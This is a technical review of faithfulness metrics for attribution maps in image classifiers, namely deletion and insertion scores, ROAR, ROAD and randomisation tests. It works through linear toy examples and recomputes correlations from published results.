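*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed the deletion and insertion scores, along with its attribution method, to evaluate maps without depending on human judgement. If a classifier recognises cars partly by the road underneath, a map that highlights the road is correct, but it would score lower when compared with a hand-drawn box around the car.

For deletion, the evaluator sets the highest-scored pixels to zero, a fixed number at a time, and records the class's softmax score after each step until the image is black. For insertion, the evaluator starts from a heavily blurred copy and restores the original pixels, highest-scored first. If $T_k$ is the set of pixels chosen by step $k$, the areas are approximately

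$$\text{deletion} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L} P_c(x \text{ without } T_k), \qquad \text{insertion} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L} P_c(\tilde{x} \text{ with } T_k \text{ restored})$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the emptied image. Some programs join the points with straight lines before taking the area. This changes the numbers but not the ranking for an image, provided that the steps are equal and every curve has the same starting and finishing outputs.

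Petsiuk and colleagues used different replacement rules for insertion and deletion. In insertion, restoring an oval patch to a plain grey canvas can make a classifier predict "balloon", and a blurred canvas has fewer sharp edges to cause such mistakes. Blur works badly for deletion because a good classifier can infer what is in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

On ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50 network, RISE scored 0.108 for deletion and 0.727 for insertion, ahead of Grad-CAM (0.123 and 0.677) and occlusion with a sliding square (0.142 and 0.662). The order was the same on VGG-16. RISE and the deletion test both black out pixels, which may have helped RISE.

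### When insertion mirrors deletion

People often treat insertion as deletion run backwards. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) shows that if both tests use the same replacement rule, the insertion area is exactly one minus the deletion area. However, the paper's formula for the deletion curve removes the lowest-scored pixels first, although its text describes the opposite order. The formula also measures the loss of output instead of the output that remains.

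Removing pixels from lowest-scored to highest-scored produces the same images as insertion, in reverse order, so the area under the output curve is the same. Removing the highest-scored pixels first produces different images, so the result can disagree with insertion.

For example, a classifier might output the larger of its first two pixels, $S(x) = \max(x_1, x_2)$, and ignore the third. All three pixels equal 1, and the test replaces removed pixels with zero. One map ranks the pixels in the order 1, 2, 3 and another ranks them 1, 3, 2.

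| Test | Outputs for map 1, 2, 3 | Mean | Outputs for map 1, 3, 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, highest-scored first | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 |
| Insertion, highest-scored first | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.75 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.75 |
| Deletion, lowest-scored first | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 |

Ordinary deletion gives a better score to the map that ranks both useful pixels highly. Insertion scores the maps equally, because one useful pixel is enough to restore the output. This difference doesn't appear with linear classifiers, where each pixel's contribution doesn't depend on which others are present. The deletion and insertion scores then add up to a constant, so both tests give the same ranking. In deep networks the rankings can differ even when both tests use the same replacement rule, and Petsiuk and colleagues' standard version uses two.

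### Occluding one pixel at a time

A simpler test restores each pixel before replacing the next. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) describes a version by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola called "faithfulness". The evaluator records the drop in output from replacing each pixel alone, as in one-pixel occlusion, and computes the Pearson correlation between these drops and the map's scores. Unlike a deletion curve, the correlation depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order.

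In the three-pixel classifier, replacing each pixel in turn with zero lowers the output by $(4, 3, 2.5)$. Gradient × input correlates perfectly with these drops, while the gradient has a correlation of −0.30. A one-pixel occlusion map that uses the test's replacement rule always has a correlation of 1, because it measures the same drops. The test also cannot detect redundancy. In the $\max(x_1, x_2)$ classifier, replacing any single pixel leaves the output at 1, so every drop is zero and the correlation is undefined.

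### Patches, steps and outputs

Samek and colleagues removed 9 × 9 patches, while Tomsett and colleagues removed single pixels to avoid making assumptions about how large the important features are. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because Tomsett and colleagues used 32 × 32 images from CIFAR-10, where one pixel is 0.1% of the image. In a large photograph, a classifier can often recover the information in a missing pixel from its neighbours, so removing single pixels may take away very little. Removing patches takes away more, but it also averages out fine detail in the attribution map.

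Computing time largely determines the number of steps. Removing one pixel at a time from a 224 × 224 image takes 50,176 runs of the network for each map, while removing 1% of the pixels at a time takes 100. Samek and colleagues needed about 36 hours on a 20-core workstation to run two configurations of their test.

How much of the image to delete is a more important decision. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) reports that Integrated Gradients made the output fall fastest at first, but that the decline then stalled. The method would therefore score higher in a test that stops early than in one that continues until the image is empty. The review connects this result with adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that fool a classifier, and notes that occlusion and LRP did not encounter them. A steep initial drop may therefore come from pixels that confuse the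 network, even if the map misses much of the object.

The evaluator also has to choose between logits and softmax scores. Petsiuk et al. and Tomsett et al. used softmax scores, while Samek et al. recorded the output of the last linear layer when they compared replacement rules. Suppose two classes have logits of 10 and 0, and removing a patch lowers the first to 6. The logit has fallen by 40%, but the softmax score has only fallen from 0.99995 to 0.998. Removing a second patch lowers the logit by another 6 and the softmax score to 0.5. Nearly all of the drop in the softmax score comes from the second patch, although it lowered the logit only one and a half times as much as the first. But softmax scores lie between 0 and 1, so images with large logits can't dominate an average.

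### How the replacement rule picks the winner

For a linear classifier, one formula gives the effect of any replacement rule. If the rule changes pixel $i$ from $x_i$ to $r_i$, the output drops by

$$w_i(x_i - r_i)$$

The best possible map for the deletion score ranks pixels by this drop. If removal sets each pixel to zero, the drop equals $w_ix_i$, which is gradient × input. If removal instead darkens each pixel by 1, then $r_i = x_i - 1$ and the drop equals $w_i$, which is the gradient.

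The table gives deletion scores for the three-pixel classifier, with image $(4, 1, 2)$ and weights $(1, 3, 1.25)$. Lower is better.

| Replacement rule | Drop from removing pixel $i$ | Gradient | Gradient × input | Best possible order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to 0 | $w_ix_i$ | 5.0 | 4.375 | 4.375 |
| Darken by 1 | $w_i$ | 6.375 | 6.94 | 6.375 |
| Set to 1 | $w_i(x_i - 1)$ | 8.125 | 6.94 | 6.625 |
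| Brighten by 1 | $-w_i$ | 12.625 | 12.06 | 11.625 |

With the same classifier, image and maps, darkening reverses the result from the first section, which used zeros. In the gradient's order, the outputs are 9.5, 6.5, 5.25 and 4.25, with a mean of 6.375. In the gradient × input order, they are 9.5, 8.5, 5.5 and 4.25, with a mean of about 6.94.

When the rule sets pixels to 1, Integrated Gradients with an all-ones baseline ranks first, ahead of both maps, because its scores are exactly $w_i(x_i - 1)$. When the rule brightens pixels, the gradient gives the worst possible order because it starts with the pixel that raises the output most.

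*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) presents two propositions about linear models. The first is that gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE all minimise the deletion score when the replacement value is zero. This agrees with the first section's result for the three-pixel classifier.

Their second proposition is that the gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal when the evaluator adds noise drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 to each removed pixel. As written, it has the wrong sign. This noise brightens a pixel by 0.5 on average, so the expected deletion score is lowest when the evaluator removes the pixels with the smallest weights first, and the gradient's order is the worst. The proposition is correct if the evaluator subtracts the noise, which is a random version of the darkening rule.

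The proposition also does not describe the uniform rule in their experiments, which replaces pixels with noise instead of adding noise to them. The replacement values average 0.5, so the matching map on a linear model is Integrated Gradients with a mid-grey baseline. Their broader claim holds despite both corrections, because different replacement rules still have different optimal maps.

### Eleven replacement rules on a real network

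Deep networks are not linear, so Picard and colleagues also measured the effect on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They scored more than 15 attribution methods under 11 replacement rules, including zeros, average colours, random noise, shuffled pixels and scrambled spatial frequencies. They recorded the logit as the output.

The deletion ranking changed a lot from rule to rule, so an author could make a favoured method look better by choosing a suitable rule. The ranking was just as unreliable on a vision transformer.

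The insertion ranking was much steadier on ResNet-50. On the transformer it depended far more on the replacement rule and was only slightly more stable than the deletion ranking. The steadiness on ResNet-50 may not be a good reason to prefer insertion, because Picard and colleagues think it comes from the test's reliance on unnatural images. They measured how unnatural each altered image was by finding its nearest neighbour among the training images, using the network's internal representation. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, whereas most of the deletion score came from images that were still fairly natural.

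Insertion begins with an emptied image, which is probably unlike any photograph the network was trained on. Picard and colleagues argue that the score therefore favours whichever method makes the image resemble the training data again in the fewest steps. If the same methods do this fastest under every replacement rule, the ranking will be stable whether or not it reflects what the classifier relied on in the original photograph.

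Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, likewise prefer deletion because it starts near the original image. They observed that sharper maps tend to do better on deletion and more spread-out maps on insertion. They use this to explain why RISE does well on insertion while their own perturbation-based method scores best on deletion.

The 80% figure is weaker evidence for deletion than against insertion. Deletion accumulates most of its area early, while the output is still high, and every method's curve starts from the same untouched image, so that area can be large without separating the methods. The methods differ in how fast the output falls, and the fall may itself come from the altered images looking strange. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) makes this point by including random masks in a comparison of attribution methods.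 It identifies lost information and isolated altered pixels as two causes of the fall.

### Looking for a better replacement

An ideal rule would remove all the information in a region and leave a natural-looking image. Samek and colleagues compared four rules using LRP maps. Blurring removed too little information, and replacing pixels with the average colour at that location didn't lower the output abruptly either. The two rules that used random colours worked better. Picard and colleagues found that existing rules that removed more information generally produced less natural-looking images.

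A generative model could fill the removed region with a plausible background, but this can put back the feature the test was meant to remove. Picard and colleagues use the example of the classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If the map correctly highlights the snow and the evaluator removes it, the generative model is likely to paint in more snow. The classifier's output then stays high, so the correct map gets a bad score. In another example, a random map and a structured map led to almost the same repainted image and therefore the same score.

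Their remedy is to make a replacement image for each classifier by searching for one that brings the activations just before the last layer as close to zero as possible. The logits then come only from the last layer's bias terms, so the image should contain no evidence for any class. During the search, they keep the strength of each spatial frequency at its average for natural images. The resulting image removed more information than the standard rules and stayed closer to the training data.

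Searching for a replacement image requires access to the network's internals and a separate optimisation for every classifier, and it may not find the best image. It improves the trade-off but doesn't show that the resulting ranking is right. In a linear model, any fixed replacement image still favours the version of Integrated Gradients that uses the same image as its baseline.

### Retraining the network

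Another approach is to train a network on the damaged images. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The evaluator computes a map for every image, replaces the highest-scored pixels, a fixed share of each image, with a constant, and trains a new network from scratch on the results. If the highest-scored pixels were the important ones, the new network's accuracy should be low.

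Retraining takes a lot of compute. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each method and each level of removal. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) tested eight methods at five levels with three runs each, which comes to 120 training runs. That was too many for ImageNet, so the test used CIFAR-10. ROAR also evaluates a method across a whole dataset, so it can't show whether the map for a particular image is good.

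More fundamentally, the new network may rely on different pixels from the old one. Suppose a classifier recognises cats only by their ears, and an accurate map leads the evaluator to remove the ears. The new network can learn to use the whiskers and do just as well. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant features are gone. ROAR therefore tests whether the removed pixels contained information that other pixels lacked, which is not quite the same as whether the original classifier used them.

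The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or right of an image. With a good map, the evaluator blanks out the object, but the new network can still classify the image correctly from which side is blank.

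To check how much this matters, they trained a network on the masks alone, with no image content. The masks came from variants of Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation on CIFAR-10. For one variant, accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for a network trained on complete images. This may help explain a result in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), where retrained networks didn't lose accuracy until 70% of the pixels chosen by Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation had been removed. The maps may have missed the important pixels, but the masks may also have revealed the classes.

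### Filling pixels from their neighbours

Rong and colleagues propose a replacement rule that makes the mask hard to see. Noisy linear imputation assumes that each removed pixel is a weighted average of the eight pixels around it:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

If the direct neighbours add up to 44 and the diagonal ones also add up to 44, the new value is $44/6 + 44/12 = 11$. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, their equations depend on each other, so the program solves them together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't detect the filled pixels by their exact averages.

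The resulting test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), does not require retraining the model. Rong and colleagues compared eight variants of Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation on CIFAR-10 and measured how similarly different versions of the test ranked them.

| Versions compared | Rank correlation, fixed colour | Rank correlation, noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scored first and lowest-scored first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
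| Highest-scored first and lowest-scored first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, highest-scored first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, lowest-scored first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Integrated Gradients combined with SmoothGrad was the best of four variants in one removal order and the worst in the other when removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour, but it was the best in both orders with the new rule. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR on the same hardware.

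These correlations measure consistency, and a consistent test can still be biased. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both ROAR and ROAD favour blurry maps. The *Fine-Grained* experiments had already suggested this for ROAR, because smoothing one method's maps brought its result level with Grad-CAM's. For ROAD, a likely reason is that a scattered map removes isolated pixels, which the program can reconstruct quite accurately from their neighbours, while a blurry map removes a solid block, whose middle pixels are harder to reconstruct because their neighbours are missing too.

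### Combining the two removal orders

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, combine both removal orders in one score, the symmetric relevance gain (SRG):

$$\mathrm{SRG} = \text{area, lowest-scored first} - \text{area, highest-scored first}$$

A good map should make the first area large and the second small. Samek and colleagues had already proposed the same difference between the two areas in an appendix, where they used it to compare replacement rules. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality More Than the Choice of Perturbation-based XAI Method for Image Explanations* (2024) applies SRG to three networks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, going from an intact image to a fully covered one in ten equal steps.

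SRG takes little compute because the evaluator only has to run the deletion test twice. Blücher and colleagues found that it made rankings more consistent across replacement rules. Picard and colleagues repeated the test with 12 attribution methods and 10 rules and found SRG about as unstable as deletion and insertion. They think Blücher and colleagues used only rules that remove relatively little information.

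The linear case shows why SRG can't solve the problem in general. With a fixed rule, the two areas add up to the same constant for every map, so SRG ranks the maps as the deletion score does. In the three-pixel classifier, replacing pixels with zeros gives gradient × input an SRG of 0.75 and the gradient −0.5. Darkening them by 1 instead gives gradient × input −0.125 and the gradient 1.0, so the winner changes as it did before. SRG can still help in deep networks if a rule's side effects are similar in both removal orders, because the subtraction then cancels some of them.

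### How reliable the scores are

Tomsett and colleagues tested whether each faithfulness measure gives consistent results and whether different measures agree. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on 10,000 images. They compared the gradient's magnitude, gradient × input, deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of LRP) and DeepSHAP, which estimates each pixel's contribution relative to reference images. As a control, they included a map from an edge detector, which doesn't use the network. They replaced pixels with either the dataset's average colour or random colours.

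When the highest-scored pixels were removed first, gradient × input ranked best with the average colour as the replacement, and DeepSHAP ranked best with random colours. Removing the lowest-scored pixels first reversed the ranking, so that the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best and gradient × input came last. Removing the lowest-scored pixels first is equivalent to insertion with the same replacement rule, so an insertion test could have ranked the edge detector among the best methods even though it ignores the classifier.

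Edge maps give low scores to large areas of plain colour, and replacing these areas with an average colour removes little that the network needs. Gradient × input and DeepSHAP have a different problem, because they also give negative scores. Their lowest-scored pixels supposedly count against the class, so removing them first should raise the output. But the network already gave 59% of the images a softmax score above 0.99, which left almost no room for a rise. Among the 1,600 images with softmax scores of 0.8 or less, both methods did better than random removal.

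Tomsett and colleagues then checked whether a measure ranks the methods in the same order from one image to the next. They used Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between images and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means that every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means that the rankings agree no better than chance. People often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value for any measure was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which had been easy to rank consistently. For the one-pixel faithfulness correlation, alpha was between 0.04 and 0.18.

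The average ranking can still be informative when alpha is low. With 10,000 images, the averages had very narrow confidence intervals, so the evaluator could be fairly sure which method scored higher overall under given settings. But the averages are a poor guide to which method will give the better map for the next image. An analyst who has to explain one medical scan needs to know the spread of scores across images as well as the average.

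The measures also disagreed with each other. Tomsett and colleagues computed AOPC in both removal orders and correlated the results across images. The correlations were positive for every method, from 0.11 for the edge detector to 0.77 for DeepSHAP. Because a high AOPC is good when the highest-scored pixels go first and bad when the lowest-scored pixels go first, a positive correlation means that a map tended to do well in one order on the images where it did badly in the other. A plausible explanation is that the network quickly stops recognising some images whichever pixels the evaluator removes.

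Tomsett and colleagues tested one small network and present their results as an illustration of what can go wrong. They recommend running the same checks on one's own model and using several measures. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* shows on several datasets that someone can deliberately change an evaluation's outcome by choosing settings that look innocent. It proposes ranking the methods across many settings instead of one. This makes it harder to pick a convenient replacement rule, although the result still depends on which rules the evaluator includes. In the three-pixel classifier, a set of mostly darkening rules would favour the gradient, while a set of mostly zero-replacement rules would favour gradient × input.

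## Comparing the two rankings on real classifiers

Checking whether the ranking gap exists outside a three-pixel example requires running both tests on the same attribution methods and the same trained networks. Most papers run only one test. Binder and colleagues ran both on gradient-based and modified-backpropagation methods, and Møller and colleagues later ran both on gradient-based and perturbation-based methods.

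### Guided Backpropagation and LRP against the gradient

Binder and colleagues used three convolutional networks trained on ImageNet: ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0. They compared the gradient, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and three versions of LRP. These versions follow the β-rule, which shares out relevance separately for positive and negative contributions:

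$$R_i = \sum_j \left((1+\beta)\,\frac{(x_iw_{ij})^+}{\sum_{i'} (x_{i'}w_{i'j})^+} - \beta\,\frac{(x_iw_{ij})^-}{\sum_{i'} (x_{i'}w_{i'j})^-}\right) R_j$$

Here $(\cdot)^+$ keeps only positive numbers and $(\cdot)^-$ only negative ones. Suppose a unit has relevance 8 and its three inputs contributed 3, 1 and −2. With β = 0 they receive 6, 2 and 0, so the negative contribution disappears. With β = 1 they receive 12, 4 and −8. The third version sets β for each unit based on its balance of negative and positive inputs, up to a limit of 3.

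Binder, Weber and colleagues ran both tests on the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set and give the settings in the supplement to their paper. For the faithfulness test, they made a blurred copy of each image and found the 30 regions with the highest average attribution score. They then replaced these regions with the matching blurred patches one at a time, highest-scored first, and recorded the softmax score. The patches were 8 or 15 pixels wide, so the test alters at most 3.8% or 13.5% of the pixels in a 224 × 224 image.

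For the randomisation test, they worked from the top layer down, scaled each map by its second moment and measured SSIM between the maps before and after. Guided Backpropagation and LRP did worst, because their maps stayed the most similar. But they clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients on the occlusion test. (The paper describes Guided Backpropagation and LRP as having "low randomization scores", which means poor results. Their SSIM values are high.)

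Binder and colleagues found this divergence surprising. They suggested that it occurs because noise in a map lowers its similarity score, and because strong activations in the lower layers persist when the higher layers are randomised.

### How far to trust the reversal

The randomisation result is not very controversial, at least for Guided Backpropagation, because Adebayo and colleagues had already found the same thing. The faithfulness result depends more on the settings.

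Blur is a weak replacement rule, and it may favour some of these methods. Blurring an even patch of sky hardly changes its pixels, so a linear classifier's output hardly changes, however much the classifier relies on the sky. Blurring an edge changes the pixels a lot. Guided Backpropagation tends to trace edges, so some of its advantage could come from highlighting patches that blur changes a lot. Scoring an edge map alongside the seven real maps would have helped to settle this, but Binder and colleagues did not include one.

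The test also stops early. With the smaller patches, the average softmax score on ResNet-50 started at around 0.7 and stayed above 0.5 for every method, so most of the evidence the classifier was using was still in the image. The results therefore show how well each method finds the few most damaging patches, not how well it ranks patches across the whole image.

The two tests also seem to have used slightly different Guided Backpropagation maps. The plot labels in Binder and colleagues' supplement indicate absolute scores for occlusion and signed scores for randomisation. This probably doesn't explain the gap, since LRP shows the same gap with signed scores in both tests, but an evaluator comparing two rankings should score identical maps.

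In the supplement, Binder and colleagues repeated the occlusion test on 4,000 more ImageNet images and on 5,000 images each from MSCOCO and PASCAL VOC, two collections of photographs that often contain several objects. For MSCOCO, they fine-tuned the ImageNet classifiers to recognise several classes at once and explained the highest-scoring class. The difference between the gradient-based methods and LRP was still visible. They also repeated the randomisation test on MSCOCO, with results similar to those on ImageNet. These repeats make it unlikely that the first 1,000 images were unusual. They are weaker evidence that the results hold for other networks, because the MSCOCO classifiers were adapted from the ImageNet ones, and they don't show whether the results depend on the replacement rule, which stayed the same.

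Binder, Montavon, Müller and Samek, who ran the experiment, helped to create both LRP and region perturbation, so their method won on a variant of their own test. I don't think this is a reason to dismiss the result, but a replication by people with no stake in LRP would be more useful than a test on another dataset.

Binder and colleagues did not test any perturbation-based method, so we can't tell from their experiment whether occlusion or RISE would also have ranked at the bottom under randomisation, as Guided Backpropagation did.

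### Adding perturbation-based methods

Møller and colleagues compared nine methods on three convolutional networks (ResNet50, ConvNeXt and VGG16) and a vision transformer (ViT). Their faithfulness score is the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better. They kept RISE's replacement rules (blur for insertion, zero for deletion). The randomisation score is the average rank correlation between a map from the trained network and a map from a randomised copy. They used 1,000 ImageNet images for faithfulness but only 100 for randomisation, which takes more computation.

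The comparison includes several methods not yet described. Grad-SHAP resembles Integrated Gradients but samples its baselines at random, and Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM. Smooth Pixel Mask searches for a smooth mask, covering 10% of the image in this experiment, that preserves the output. Information Bottleneck Attribution (IBA) adds noise to the image and searches for the parts that have to stay clean. NEMt and Ra-NEM each train a second network to predict which pixels matter, using masked images and the classifier's responses to them. Møller and colleagues developed Ra-NEM and trained it on the insertion curve itself, which gives it an obvious advantage in the faithfulness column.

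| Method | Type | Faithfulness | Randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | Perturbation | 0.494 | 0.051 |
| IBA | Perturbation | 0.455 | −0.222 |
| NEMt | Perturbation | 0.423 | 0.186 |
| RISE | Perturbation | 0.422 | −0.017 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Gradient of an inner layer | 0.390 | −0.082 |
| Smooth Pixel Mask | Perturbation | 0.386 | 0.138 |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradient | 0.374 | 0.016 |
| Grad-SHAP | Gradient | 0.343 | 0.015 |
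| Gradient (magnitude) | Gradient | 0.294 | 0.075 |

The averages do not all cover the same networks. IBA has no version for transformers, so its scores come from the three convolutional networks. On those three, RISE averages 0.451 for faithfulness, and IBA's lead over it shrinks from 0.033 to 0.004. The randomisation scores for Grad-CAM++ also leave out the transformer. NEMt's 0.186 is the average for ResNet50 and ConvNeXt, although a footnote lists ResNet50 and ViT. Including its ViT result would lower the average to 0.138.

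### Correlating the two columns

Møller and colleagues did not calculate how well the two rankings agree. The correlations below are our own arithmetic from their table.

One has to decide first what counts as a good randomisation score. If the best score is the one nearest zero, Grad-SHAP comes first and IBA last. The squared rank differences between the columns then sum to 176, and

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 176}{9 \times 80} \approx -0.47$$

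If lower signed scores are better, IBA comes first, the squared differences sum to 100 and the correlation is +0.17.

| Methods included | Nearest zero is best | Lowest is best |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | −0.47 | +0.17 |
| Six with no noted gaps in coverage | −0.14 | +0.14 |

The choice between the signed score and its absolute value matters mostly for IBA. Its score of −0.222 means that pixels with high scores on the trained network tended to get low scores on the random one. The map has changed, but two unrelated maps would have a correlation of about zero, and a clearly negative one suggests that both maps contain the same pattern, inverted in one of them. I think the absolute value is better for measuring how much of the old map is left. Someone who only wants the heatmap to look different might reasonably prefer the signed score.

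None of the four correlations is distinguishable from chance. For two unrelated rankings, a rank correlation would be surprising only if its magnitude reached about 0.7 with nine methods, or about 0.89 with six.

### Differences too small to rank

The randomisation scores of Grad-SHAP, Integrated Gradients and RISE are 0.015, 0.016 and 0.017 away from zero. Ranking them first, second and third gives these differences of 0.001 the same weight as the difference of 0.034 between RISE and Ra-NEM.

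These tiny differences are not evidence that one method is better than another. All three methods pass because their maps before and after randomisation are practically unrelated, which is as well as a method can do on this test. The differences are mostly due to chance in the evaluator's choice of images, the random weights and, for RISE, the random masks.

The scores of smooth maps are especially imprecise, because neighbouring pixels have similar values. If a map behaves like 50 independent values, the correlation between two unrelated maps will typically be about 0.14 away from zero. Averaging over 100 independent images reduces this to 0.014, and also averaging over four networks reduces it to 0.007, which is still several times the difference between the scores being ranked.

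Among the six methods with complete coverage, treating these three as tied changes the correlation from −0.14 to 0.03, and reversing their order makes it 0.20. So a change of 0.002 in the scores would be enough to turn a slight disagreement between the tests into a slight agreement.

Averaging signed scores across networks creates the opposite problem by hiding large differences. Grad-CAM++ scored 0.240 on ResNet50, −0.002 on ConvNeXt and −0.485 on VGG16, which average to only −0.082. A negative score on ConvNeXt also brings Ra-NEM's average closer to zero, at 0.051, while its average absolute score is about 0.10.

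Computing the correlation within each network avoids this. With distance from zero as the criterion, the correlation is weak and negative on all four networks: −0.37 on ResNet50, −0.24 on VGG16, −0.12 on ConvNeXt and −0.04 on ViT.

Some of the best randomisation scores may also have been easy to get. Integrated Gradients scored between 0.012 and 0.017 on every network, whereas *Playing the Network Backward* found absolute correlations of 0.21 to 0.28 for the same method. This suggests that Møller and colleagues compared signed maps. If so, the symmetry argument from the section on the randomisation test applies, and the expected scores of Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP are about zero whether or not their maps depend on the lower layers.

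### Three replacement rules

Møller and colleagues also checked whether the replacement rule affects the faithfulness ranking. They recomputed the score for three methods on ConvNeXt, using the same rule for insertion and deletion. The last column gives the score for the same network from the main experiment, which used blur for insertion and zeros for deletion.

| Method | Noise | Zero | Blur | Blur for insertion, zero for deletion |
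|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.429 | 0.466 | 0.261 | 0.468 |
| RISE | 0.266 | 0.267 | 0.198 | 0.253 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.138 | 0.191 | 0.160 | 0.332 |

They conclude that the scores are sensitive to the rule but the ranking appears stable. The ranking is stable across the first three columns, but in the fourth, Integrated Gradients overtakes RISE by a wide margin.

The reason must lie in the insertion test, because the fourth column and the zero column use the same deletion test. The difference between them is how much the insertion score rises when the starting image is blurred instead of black. Assuming the images were the same, the rise is 0.141 for Integrated Gradients, 0.002 for Ra-NEM and −0.014 for RISE. Integrated Gradients tends to pick out scattered pixels, which look like noise on a black image but may restore enough detail on a blurred one for the classifier to recognise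 the object. This explanation is a guess, but by these figures, mixing the rules helped Integrated Gradients far more than the others.

Results from a different measure agree with the unmixed columns. Møller and colleagues measured how much of an image they had to set to zero before ConvNeXt changed its predicted class. They had to zero 43.8% of the image with RISE, 53.2% with Integrated Gradients and 21.2% with Ra-NEM, where less is better. These results cover only three methods and one network, so they don't contradict the much larger comparison by Picard and colleagues, in which the deletion ranking changed a lot from rule to rule.

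### Gradient-based and perturbation-based methods

The two experiments share only two methods, the gradient and Integrated Gradients, and one architecture, ResNet-50. Binder and colleagues left out perturbation-based methods, and Møller and colleagues left out Guided Backpropagation and LRP. Since the similarity measures and faithfulness scores also differ, we can't combine the two rankings to find out whether, say, LRP is more faithful than RISE.

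Together, the two experiments support the view that gradient-based methods tend to do better on randomisation tests than on faithfulness measures. In both, Integrated Gradients attributions changed a lot when the weights were randomised, but the method scored poorly on faithfulness when the evaluator altered the pixels. The plain gradient ranked last of nine methods for faithfulness in the second experiment, although its randomisation score was only middling.

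Perturbation-based methods scored higher on faithfulness on average. Four of the five beat every gradient-based method in the table, and the fifth, Smooth Pixel Mask, lost only to Grad-CAM++. This doesn't hold on every network. Integrated Gradients outscored RISE on ViT (0.456 to 0.336) but not on VGG16 (0.313 to 0.532). Møller and colleagues suspect that smooth masks suit some convolutional networks but not networks that process an image in patches, such as ViT and ConvNeXt.

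The randomisation scores of these perturbation-based methods have no common pattern. RISE stayed within 0.034 of zero, while Smooth Pixel Mask reached 0.275 on ConvNeXt and IBA reached −0.301 on VGG16. A perturbation-based method can do well on both tests, as RISE did on ResNet50, so the gap that Binder and colleagues found for Guided Backpropagation and LRP does not apply to all faithful methods.

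Noise may account for some of the gradient-based methods' poor faithfulness. Møller and colleagues report that FORgrad, which filters fine-grained noise out of gradients, raised Integrated Gradients' score from 0.374 to 0.407. They present both figures as ResNet50 results, but 0.374 is the average over all four networks (the ResNet50 score is 0.397), so the true improvement is unclear, both for ResNet50 and on average.

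### Other studies with both criteria

*Playing the Network Backward* reports both criteria for a wider set of methods, including LRP and the perturbation-based methods KernelSHAP and LIME. LIME hides patches of similar colour and fits a simple model to the responses. The paper's faithfulness measures include pixel flipping and selectivity. Pixel flipping replaces the highest-scored pixels with the image's average colour and takes the area under the logit curve for the first 20% of the removals. Selectivity removes patches of 39 × 39 pixels until none are left. Lower scores are better on both measures.

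The contrast between the gradient and LRP also appears here. On VGG-16, ε-LRP kept more rank structure after randomisation than the other 10 existing methods, with a correlation of 0.341, yet had the best pixel-flipping score, 8.61. The gradient had a correlation of 0.013 and a score of 10.96. On the transformer, ViT-B/16, the gradient had the correlation closest to zero of 12 methods and the worst pixel-flipping score. These results confirm the contrast with a different replacement rule and similarity measure. They are not fully independent, because some of the researchers belong to the same Berlin institute as several of Binder's co-authors.

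But the same results include methods that do well on both tests. On ViT-B/16, γ-LRP had a correlation of only 0.027 and the second-best pixel-flipping score.

We again correlate the rankings, using distance from zero as the randomisation criterion. We leave out the methods the paper proposes and, on ResNet-50, the blank maps from LIME and KernelSHAP.

| Network | Methods | Randomisation and pixel flipping | Randomisation and selectivity |
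|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 11 | −0.24 | +0.15 |
| ResNet-50 | 9 | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | 12 | 0.00 | +0.20 |

These values are close enough to zero to be due to chance, which suggests that the two tests are roughly unrelated over a broad set of methods. The near-complete reversal in Binder and colleagues' experiment is due in large part to which methods it included. Three were gradient-based methods that vary a lot under randomisation, and the others were two kinds of modified backpropagation that don't.

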